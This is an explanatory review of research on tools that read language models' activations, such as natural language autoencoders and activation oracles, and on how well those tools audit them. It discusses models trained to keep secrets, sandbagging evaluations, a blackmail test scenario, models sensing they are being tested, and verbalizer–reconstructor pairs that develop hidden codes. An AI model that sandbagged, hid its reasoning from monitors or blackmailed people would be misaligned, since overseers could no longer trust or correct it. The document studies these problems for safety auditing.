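| Information given to the agent | No explanation (%) | True explanations (%) | False explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
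| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models to explain themselves worked better than any tool when their explanations were truthful, but did slightly more harm than good when they were false. Gradients, the scores behind the simplest saliency maps, added about 3 points. Relevance patching, a related method, added about 4 or 5 points where explanations were missing or false. The other tools added almost nothing.

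For comparison, Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that searches for decision trees consistent with the 10 examples and takes a majority vote among them. It never examines the model's internals, but it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, about the same as the best tools. The program has an advantage because the form of the rules is built in. Even so, the best interpretability method in the comparison helped an agent about as much as knowing that the rule is a small decision tree.

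The gradient methods were better at showing which fields matter than these accuracies suggest. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the agents' F1 score for naming the right fields from 62% to 78%. The agents still had to work out each threshold, such as the horsepower at which a decision flips, because the tool did not provide it.

Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed. On the car models, they analyzed what explained the variation in the importance that each tool assigned to five of the fields. Whether a field was part of the model's rule explained 56% of the variation for relevance patching but only 2% for the logit lens. Another 47% of the logit lens's variation depended on which field it was scoring, so the same fields tended to score highly whatever the model had learned. Its scores mostly reflected the contents of the prompt. Text-only baselines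 expose the same weakness in verbalizers, but here the researchers could measure it directly because they had chosen the rules.

An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve on these results and gained only 1 or 2 points over relevance patching. The main comparison includes no verbalizers, so it is still unknown whether an activation oracle could name the fields a model uses.

### Are planted facts stored like learned ones?

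All of these tests assume that a model stores a planted fact in much the same way as one it learned during ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are informative even if this assumption is false, because a tool that does poorly on a small model and a simple rule is unlikely to work in a real audit. This argument holds only if planted information is easier to read than information learned in ordinary training.

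Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on a single subject leaves easily detected traces in its activations, even on unrelated text. Developers of model organisms try to reduce this effect by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models. It isn't clear how well this works. The three secret words remained readable throughout the user's message, and Zhong and colleagues saw no benefit from adding general-purpose data to their training. Tools may therefore seem more effective on secret-keeping models than they would on a model whose unwanted goal is one of thousands of things it learned.

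Planted biographies seem to have the opposite problem. The models that Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned answered more than 80% of open questions correctly, such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?", but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", which is barely better than chance. A person who knew Maria's favorite sport could answer both. The models may have learned to continue a biography without forming a representation of Maria that they could use for other purposes. If so, the activations at her name would contain little for an oracle to find.

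The oracles' results complicate this explanation. On the yes/no questions, the oracles for Qwen and Llama did better than the fine-tuned models, so the activations must have contained some information that the models failed to use in that format. But the linear probe's average of 25% on the fantasy personas suggests that this information is weakly represented or hard to extract. A verbalizer's low score on planted biographies may therefore depend as much on how the target model learned them as on how well the verbalizer reads activations.

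The answer key is also imperfect because it records what the researchers trained into the model, while a verbalizer is supposed to describe what the model represents at a particular moment. For the Taboo models, the secret word is relevant to every turn of the game, so it makes sense to look for it almost anywhere. But a model processing "My name is Maria Silva" need not retrieve her favourite board game. Taking the activations just before the model answers a question about that board game would make the key more trustworthy, as long as the tool doesn't also receive activations from the answer itself.

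Li and colleagues suggest using facts that the target model learned through ordinary training but that its verbalizer could not have learned. If the target's training data end a year later than the verbalizer's, the target will have learned about elections and sports results that the verbalizer can't supply. The verbalizer would have to come from an older version of the target or from a different model. LIT did badly at reading activations from another model family, but the verbalizers that found "moon", "ship" and "snow" were reading models that had changed since the verbalizers were trained.

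## Natural language autoencoders: accurate reconstruction from false explanations

Auditors' findings about a planted secret can be checked against the known answer, but an auditor who examines an ordinary model has no such answer. Natural language autoencoders can be scored without one, on any activation, by measuring how closely the second model can rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

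### Training on the round trip

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the target model. One becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a special token. The researchers replace that token's list of numbers with an activation from the target, usually taken about two-thirds of the way through the layers. The verbalizer then writes an explanation, which consists of four or five short passages. The other copy becomes the reconstructor. The researchers cut it off after the layer the activation came from, give it only the explanation, and train it to output the original activation.

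Plain copies of the target fail at this. A language model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer's first explanations are nonsense. The researchers therefore give both copies a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so at this stage the verbalizer learns to output what a good reader would guess.

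The next stage is reinforcement learning, which doesn't use summaries. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each explanation gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original activation. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce explanations with higher rewards, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new explanations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start.

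Write h for an activation, ĥ(z) for the reconstruction from explanation z, and h̄ for the average activation. After scaling every activation to length 1, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) for the first, its squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If it gets the second exactly right, the average error is 0.2, and the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The warm start typically yields an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models in the paper.

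### Why reconstruction looks like ground truth

Researchers can check a reconstruction precisely because they have an exact record of the activation's numbers, even though they don't know what the activation means. The reconstruction score also seems to avoid the problem with checking explanations against facts about Alice. If the target model wrongly represents her as British, the word "British" should help the reconstructor more than "Portuguese" does. Anthropic presents reconstruction as a substitute for directly checking whether an explanation is accurate, which nobody can do.

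However, the reward depends only on how accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation, and a false explanation can produce an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish between identifying an activation and describing what it does. They imagine an explanation with two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to identify the activation, the second claim adds nothing to the score. A claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class could score equally well in its place. In practice, the second claim would probably change the reconstruction a little, but the reward would depend on whether the change made the reconstruction more accurate, not on whether the claim was true.

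Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this. Take a working autoencoder and rewrite all its explanations by a reversible rule σ, such as exchanging "Lisbon" and "Leeds" wherever they occur. Then have the reconstructor undo the exchange before it processes the text:

ĥ_new(σ(z)) = ĥ(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = ĥ(z)

The reconstructions and the FVE are unchanged, but a reader who takes the explanations at face value will now wrongly believe that Alice grew up in Leeds. So no FVE is high enough to guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

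The proof concerns what is possible, and the warm start makes a wholesale exchange of words unlikely. But the warm start and the penalty mainly preserve a style of writing, and the reconstruction objective doesn't require even that. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs without a warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up.

### Evaluations with anticipated answers

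Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether explanations become more informative during training, using five evaluations where they could predict what an activation should contain. The tasks include classifying a text, recognising its continuation, inferring a user's traits (such as gender or occupation), and answering questions about hints and about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Scores improved with training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

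Some improvements were small. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder went from 83% to 86% on classification, so most of this ability came from the warm start, when it was learning to imitate summaries of text. It had a lower FVE than the two Haiku autoencoders throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. The target models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but the result is a reason not to rank autoencoders for different models by FVE.

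The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five tasks. They use the evaluations only to compare autoencoders with one another, especially at different points in the same training run. This is reasonable, but text inversion could still be causing the improvement. A verbalizer that learned to recover more of the prompt would give the reconstructor more information and would also answer more questions correctly.

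They do observe some text inversion, since explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the input. They argue that it can't be complete, because an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. Within that limit, they suggest, describing the model's internal processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting the input. But a verbalizer can do well on these evaluations without recovering a whole text, because the topic and the last few words would often be enough to pick out the right continuation.

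### Tests for a hidden code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could also develop a code, in which explanations carry information beyond their plain meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by rewriting explanations and measuring the drop in FVE. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

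Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation into two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims to make it coherent. The researchers reasonably attribute both drops to lost information. Since contradictory claims can't all be true, the second drop also suggests that some false claims had improved the reconstruction.

Paraphrasing an explanation would not expose a code made of ordinary false statements, because the paraphrase would make the same false claims. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small models trained on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the true content of every activation is known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. One code used a detail that the target model had not yet reached in the text, so the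 activation could not have contained it. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately from the verbalizer, dependence on the coded wording fell from 53–89% of cases to 8–23%, while dependence on true claims remained.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Denamganaï also tested autoencoders that Anthropic had released for two open models, using reconstructors from outside the original pair. The results suggested a private convention in the Gemma 3 12B autoencoder but not in the Qwen2.5-7B one.

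### False claims that help reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim about the input text in the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's explanations. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names or details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might include a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and giving weight to claims that recur.

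They also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were too noisy to be useful for checking a single claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this order if the score measured only closeness to the right activation, since a related falsehood is closer than an unrelated one. They argue that if the score measured truth, deleting any false claim would have the same effect. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, although a reward that favoured true claims should have lowered it.

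*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased along with FVE. The paper also tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in their explanations either contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a language model given only the explanations picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

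Part of the trouble, according to the paper, is that reconstruction ignores some true information. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve with explanation z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The lowest error is 2 with or without the explanation, so the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

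The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives its reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the explanation "horizontal" lets the reconstructor work out that the original pointed right, and the verbalizer is rewarded. On the three open models, Flow-NLA reduced the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support from 78–84% to 61–73%, while the explanations stayed about as useful. The paper acknowledges that the new reward still doesn't require the text to support a claim.

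A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbalizer's explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and in one transcript before the text contained any plausible clue. A check against the text would have counted these mentions as confabulation. But they led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English and left the response in its original language. The explanations also provided information that the prompt could not in the reward-model-bias audit. Agents with the autoencoder won that audit 12–15% of the time without the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

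Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested explanations by causal intervention. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers took the explanation at one token of the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. They conclude that the explanation captures a belief that influences the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the model may have responded to the added vector as it would to a new instruction. The experiment is also mainly a test of the reconstructor, which turned the edit into a vector with roughly the right effect. The reconstructor might have done so even if the verbalizer's original explanation had been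 wrong.

Denamganaï measured directly whether explanations help a reader distinguish true statements from false ones. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions that changed one or two claims. Another language model ranked the accounts using only the verbalizer's explanation. On a scale where 0% means no better than using an explanation from a different conversation and 100% means a perfect ranking, the ranking model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. When given the transcript instead, it scored 92–100%. The explanations were much more useful for the easier task of identifying which conversation an account described, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

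Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations reflected a hint's effect on the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The transcript does not settle whether the hint caused the answer, so Denamganaï ran the model again without the hint to find out. A linear probe recovered this information from the activations of both models, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

### False starting summaries and remarks about Carthage

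The warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses, so the final explanations might depend more on Claude than on the activations. To test this, a team in 2026 repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B with altered summaries. They used Anthropic's released code but trained on 20,000 documents instead of 100,000.

In one version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a line from the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added this sentence to its explanations, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of 780 iterations. In another version, Claude expressed a love of Carthage in each summary, for instance by comparing a list of retailers to the city's merchant networks. This took slightly longer to disappear, with Carthage mentioned in 9% of explanations after 100 iterations and 0.6%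 after 200. At the end, two explanations in a thousand still mentioned the name, one of them in reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed affection for Carthage.

This is encouraging, because it means an irrelevant opinion in the summaries doesn't automatically end up in the tool's account of the model. The explanations could be at most 150 tokens long, and a remark that is the same for every activation uses some of those tokens without helping the reconstructor.

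The team then asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but entirely false. For a notice about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored each claim in the explanations of 1,000 new texts by how well it fitted the text. The team called a fitting claim "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody knows what the model was computing.

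| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false summaries almost matched the ordinary autoencoder on reconstruction, while 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The ordinary autoencoder's claims became less plausible as its reconstructions improved. Together with the Carthage results, this suggests that training removes words that carry no information about the activation, whether or not they are true. A remark about Carthage disappears because it is the same for every text, while an invented origin for a Latin American craft depends on the text and can still help the reconstructor.

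The team offers two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true fragments might account for most of it. Even when Claude was supposed to make everything up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the passage about the last token affects the reconstruction far more than the other passages do. When the team trained an autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each summary, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

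The false claims might also carry information. If Claude invents one kind of falsehood about textiles and another about exercise machines, a reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which text. Dingeto's template experiments show that this can happen.

Both may be partly right. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction, although Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general meaning. An informal experiment on Qwen3.6-27B suggests that specific details matter more. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind lowered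 the FVE by 0.22, whereas rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of the replaced details were already false. The two results may be compatible if several details in an explanation give the same clue, because changing one would leave the others in place.

In a quick follow-up on Qwen2.5-7B that also bears on text inversion, the reconstructor received the exact last 64 tokens of the text instead of an explanation. The FVE was 0.81, higher than with any of the explanations. The experimenter has little confidence in this result. If it holds up, quoting recent text would help the reconstructor more than describing the model's processing, at least for this model, and the main obstacle is that the verbalizer can't recover the words accurately enough.

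Qwen2.5-7B is small and old by current standards, and larger autoencoders make fewer false claims. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The Opus autoencoder's FVE was only 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen version in the table. It is unknown whether a frontier model's autoencoder would also keep producing almost entirely false explanations after a false start.

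### Evaluation awareness, where nobody knows the true answer

Because there is no record of what Claude suspects, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower how strongly Claude believes it is being tested, and checked whether the verbalizer's output changed in the same direction. They sampled 50 tokens from each response by Opus 4.6 and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in any of the 50 explanations.

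Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion. In ordinary use, measured awareness was 4%, or two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming. Both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.

The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made the compound and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

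Text inversion could explain both of these results, because the text changed each time. Steering comes closer to ruling this out, because the prompt stays the same. The researchers computed a vector from the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it, even on exam-style benchmarks where Claude never mentioned a test.

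The increase is less informative than the decrease. The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may only have described what they added, much as the activation oracle detected an added pirate vector. The decrease suggests that the original explanations depended on something in Claude's activations along the same direction.

It is less clear that this something is a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing that a prompt is artificial, or representing a benchmark's format, would respond to all three changes in the same way. The examples that the grader counted as awareness lend this objection some support. One reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which describes what a problem looks like. A programmer could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without suspecting that anyone was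 testing them.

Even if the measure tracks Claude's suspicions, a measured awareness of 20% doesn't mean that Claude assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that it suspects a test in one transcript out of five. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the measure and the suspicions move in the same direction. The percentage depends heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently had a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, 22% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens sampled from each, and 63% would with 200.

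The measure can also miss suspicions that Claude states openly. In a scenario testing whether Claude will resort to blackmail, measured awareness was lower than the rate at which Claude wrote that it might be in a test. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response of thousands, but even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A low reading is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

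## Maths problems solved without written working

It is easier to say what a model has to work out to solve a maths problem than what Claude suspects, which nobody knows. To find how many 24-cent cans of soup a dollar buys, it has to do something like divide 100 by 24 and round down. If the model must answer immediately, any such steps take place in its activations, and a good verbalizer should be able to report them.

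In June 2026, researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, tested whether natural language autoencoders can do this. They concluded that the publicly available ones possibly can, but not reliably.

### The problems and the grades

The researchers used 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 from American middle-school contests and about 300 from Hungarian high-school ones. The target models were Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and then the new problem, stated five times because repetition slightly improves accuracy. The model had to output its solution immediately.

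The verbalizer received a single activation, from the last token before the answer and about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This is a sensible place to look, because accuracy changed little when the researchers hid most of the processing at the tokens between the problem and the last token. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues found something similar for short sums in Llama 3 8B (*All for One*, 2025). They stopped tokens from exchanging information for nearly the first half of the layers, let the last token collect information from the others in two layers, and then cut it off again. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model still solved 99.5% of those the full model got right. The last token can therefore do nearly all of this arithmetic by itself, in the second half of the network.

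Five copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each explanation, and the researchers took the median grade. The graders assessed seven things:

- whether the explanation predicted the model's output
- whether it gave the correct answer
- whether it restated the problem
- whether it indicated the method the model used
- whether it gave the intermediate values
- whether its reasoning led coherently to the output
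- whether it revealed the mistake behind a wrong output

### What the explanations contained

Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, so on many of them there may have been little reasoning to find. The researchers therefore focused on the 123 easiest problems, those that Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a typical entrant in a selective American high-school contest could solve within a minute. Gemma and Llama each got 45 of these right and 78 wrong.

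| Explanations that | Gemma, correct (%) | Gemma, wrong (%) | Llama, correct (%) | Llama, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentioned the output | 84 | 47 | 78 | 38 |
| singled out the output | 42 | 0 | 44 | 10 |
| hinted at reasoning that could lead to it | 76 | 14 | 60 | 21 |
| resembled a chain of reasoning | 16 | 1 | 16 | 0 |

The test in the first row is easy to pass. A plain text search for the output number reproduces more than 98% of those grades, and the explanations tend to list several numbers. For the soup problem, Gemma's explanation included both 4 and 41. To count as singling out the output, an explanation had to let a grader predict the output with reasonable confidence. The explanations of Qwen's activations were nearly useless.

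One of the best explanations concerned the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the answer, 2, along with some irrelevant numbers. The fraction is what the formula gives before simplification, and the explanation included neither point. It also appeared when the prompt had different examples and contained the problem only once.

Even a good explanation may describe something that the model recalled but did not use. When asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma correctly answered 20, and the explanation included the general formula n(n − 3)/2. But Gemma could have memorised the answer, in which case the answer might have appeared much earlier than the formula. The researchers found the formula in explanations from layer 38 onwards and the answer from layer 39, which they treat as weak evidence against memorisation.

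The contrast between correct and wrong outputs could also arise in two ways. Gemma may reason more coherently on problems it gets right. Or the verbalizer may guess the problem and the output and then make up reasoning to connect them, which is much easier when the output is correct. The explanations usually garble the problem (one changed soup to candy), which suggests that the verbalizer doesn't have an accurate copy of it. But the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down, since its explanations are short and repeating the problem may not be the best use of the space.

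### Comparing the autoencoder with an average

The researchers tried to find out whether the explanations carry enough detail to distinguish one calculation from another. They used the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, a counterpart of the FVE:

FVU = (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − m‖²)

Here h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction from the explanation, and m is the average of all the activations in the test set, each scaled to length 1. A perfect autoencoder has an FVU of 0. An FVU above 1 means that guessing m every time would be more accurate than using the explanations.

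The result depends heavily on the test set. Activations from ordinary web text vary a lot, so their average is a poor guess and easy to beat. Activations from the last token of maths prompts are much more alike. On a sample of 100 problems, the average beat Qwen's autoencoder but not Gemma's or Llama's. The researchers then varied only the price in the soup problem, which changes how many cans a dollar buys. On these variants, the average beat all three autoencoders.

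The explanations could still have contained information about the price. Suppose that two variants have the activations (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their average, scaled to length 1, is (0, 1), at a squared distance of 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.4 from each. If the autoencoder reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each squared error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, and the FVU is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The reconstructions distinguish the variants perfectly, but they score worse than using the scaled average for both, because they share an error of −0.8 in the second coordinate.

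A constant offset caused some of the error in Qwen's reconstructions. After a reader asked about this, the researchers shifted all the reconstructions by the same amount so that their average matched that of the real activations. On the 123 easiest problems, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions were then more accurate than the constant guess, whereas most had been less accurate before. (The same correction reduces the FVU in the example from 2 to about 0.16.) Qwen's autoencoder could therefore distinguish one problem from another. It showed almost no sign of distinguishing the soup variants, while Gemma's clearly distinguished them and Llama's did so slightly.

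None of the three autoencoders had an FVU below 1 on the variants. An FVU below 1 would have been strong evidence that an autoencoder's explanations contained information about the price in some form, because the autoencoder would have reconstructed the activations more accurately than is possible without that information. This evidence is missing for the kind of detail that a calculation depends on.

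### Explanations invented from the problem

For a second control, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent explanations. Sonnet received the text of a problem and ten real explanations to imitate, but no activations. The researchers passed each invented explanation to the autoencoder's reconstructor and measured how closely the output matched the real activation. A single invented explanation usually did worse than the real one, but the best of ten did as well as the real one.

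This comparison slightly favours Sonnet, because picking the best of ten requires the real activation. But a choice among ten options supplies at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, far less information than a paragraph of text. The real explanations therefore scored no better than a capable reader of the problem could in a few attempts, so their reconstruction scores are no evidence that the explanations report the target's reasoning.

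An invented explanation can still be true. Sonnet can solve these problems, so if it wrote that the model was dividing 100 by 24, it may well have been right. But it would have written the same thing about a model that was guessing. The researchers suggest turning the control into a measurement by counting how many invented explanations it takes to match the real one. That number should be very large for a tool that reports details nobody could infer from the problem.

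The researchers consider the result weak evidence against a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor. If the two relied heavily on one, text from an outside model should have done worse.

### Mistakes as a test

Problems that the target model gets wrong test a verbalizer more strictly than problems it gets right. A verbalizer that recovers the soup problem can do the division itself, so a correct description of the division is weak evidence that it read the target's working. If the target made a mistake, a verbalizer that solved the problem itself would normally describe the correct method, so a description of the actual mistake would be much stronger evidence.

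Gemma gave 763 wrong outputs on the full set of problems. Only 3.5% of the explanations contained even a hint of a mistake that might account for the output, and the graders were reasonably confident that it did in only two cases.

The more striking of the two came from a problem that asks for the smallest positive integer n such that 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, because 65 and 63 are both composite, but Gemma's output was 561. The verbalizer's explanation referred to "Carmichael properties" and to the smallest composite number that is a pseudoprime. Carmichael numbers are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and the smallest is 561. Gemma seemed to have confused the question with a more famous one, and the explanation seemed to show this.

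The researchers then tried to get the same insight without the activation. Claude Opus 4.7 easily guessed the mistake from the problem and the wrong output. Gemma, prompted to make up explanations from the same information, mentioned Carmichael numbers in three out of ten attempts. Since the verbalizer began as a copy of Gemma, it could have made the same association.

They also tried the kind of causal intervention that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used with odd and even numbers. They edited the explanation so that it described the right problem and steered Gemma with the resulting change in the reconstruction. In the Carmichael case, Gemma's output changed from 561 to the correct answer, 6. This alone doesn't show that the explanation had identified the cause of the error, because vectors made in the same way from other problems also corrected the answer 17% of the time. Across 65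 problems that looked suitable for correction, the problem's own vector fixed 11 and a vector from a random other problem fixed 10. Apparently Gemma's wrong answers to these problems are so fragile that steering with almost any vector will sometimes change them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a random vector as their control. A vector from another edited explanation is a more demanding control, and it is needed to test whether a correction depends on what the explanation says about the problem.

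The other confident case was no more successful. The problem asks for the largest integer x for which (12 − x) ÷ 3x is a non-negative integer. The explanation suggested that Gemma was solving for values of x where 3x divides 12, which fits its wrong output of 4. Correcting that step and steering Gemma changed its next token but didn't produce the right answer, 12.

A reader can also sometimes guess the cause of a mistake from the wrong answer itself. One of the easiest problems is to count the three-digit numbers whose digits are distinct primes in increasing order. There are four prime digits (2, 3, 5 and 7) and four ways to choose three of them, so the answer is 4. Gemma's output was 10, and the explanation mentioned choosing "3 from 5". That would account for the error, but a reader with only the problem and the output could make the same guess, because choosing three from five gives 10.

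Opus tried to identify Gemma's errors with and without the explanations. For 61% of the errors, all three judges rated its two guesses as definitely the same. Either many of the errors are obvious or the explanations add little. A good test would keep only the errors that neither a strong model nor the target model can identify from the problem and the output alone.

### An oracle that solved the problems itself

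The researchers also tried an activation oracle built on Qwen3-8B. When they gave it the activations from the text of a problem, it could reliably produce a fluent chain of reasoning that led to the right answer. But it seemed to do so just as often when Qwen's own answer was badly wrong. The oracle had probably recovered the problem and solved it itself. Someone who checked it only on problems that Qwen got right would have concluded it was an excellent tool.

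To make this harder, the researchers had Qwen write a row of x's before its answer and gave the oracle only the activations from there onwards. The oracle still wrote fluent solutions, but sometimes to a different problem. For the soup question, it described how many 25-cent coins make a dollar and got 4, which is also the right number of cans. In another case, it described a bucket that loses two gallons every ten minutes as a container filling at two litres every ten minutes.

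These answers at least depended on the problem, unlike the oracle's answers to arithmetic questions in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. The wording of the question may explain some of the difference. The Alignment Forum researchers found that one request, which asked the oracle to show each step, worked far better than close variants of it.

### Why the scores are low

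A poor score might mean that the target model, Gemma, did no reasoning of the expected kind. Gemma may have guessed on harder problems, and even on easy ones it may not have computed an output by the layer that the verbalizer reads, in which case no tool could have identified the output there. Linear probes trained to predict the first token of Gemma's output were right about 80% of the time at the last layer, but at the verbalizer's layer they did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35% of the time.

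However, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made sets of ten prompts that were identical except for one digit in a maths question. A probe that could compare the ten prompts identified the digit at the last token with an average accuracy of at least 0.79 in each of four models. An ordinary probe, which gets one prompt at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27 (chance is 0.10). Even after 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 0.52. The activations contained the digit, but its effect on them was small compared with everything else that varies between questions. The Gemma probes, which had little training data, could have missed the output in the same way.

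Successful probes are ambiguous too. Every word or digit that Shalev Merin varied, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, left a trace at the last token. A probe that seems to find a sum may therefore be combining traces of the two numbers that the model was supposed to add.

Interventions give a clearer answer about where a model keeps its working. Shalev Merin used two-step problems in which the model needs one sum, b, to calculate the answer. Merin replaced the activations between b's equation and the answer position with those from a different problem. If the model had worked out b early and carried it forward, the answer should have changed to match the other problem's b. This happened in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, compared with 88–90% when the replaced activations came from one of the original numbers. The model apparently doesn't carry b forward by itself, so a verbalizer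 that doesn't mention b at those positions is not making an error. The result doesn't establish what happens at the answer position, where the autoencoders were reading.

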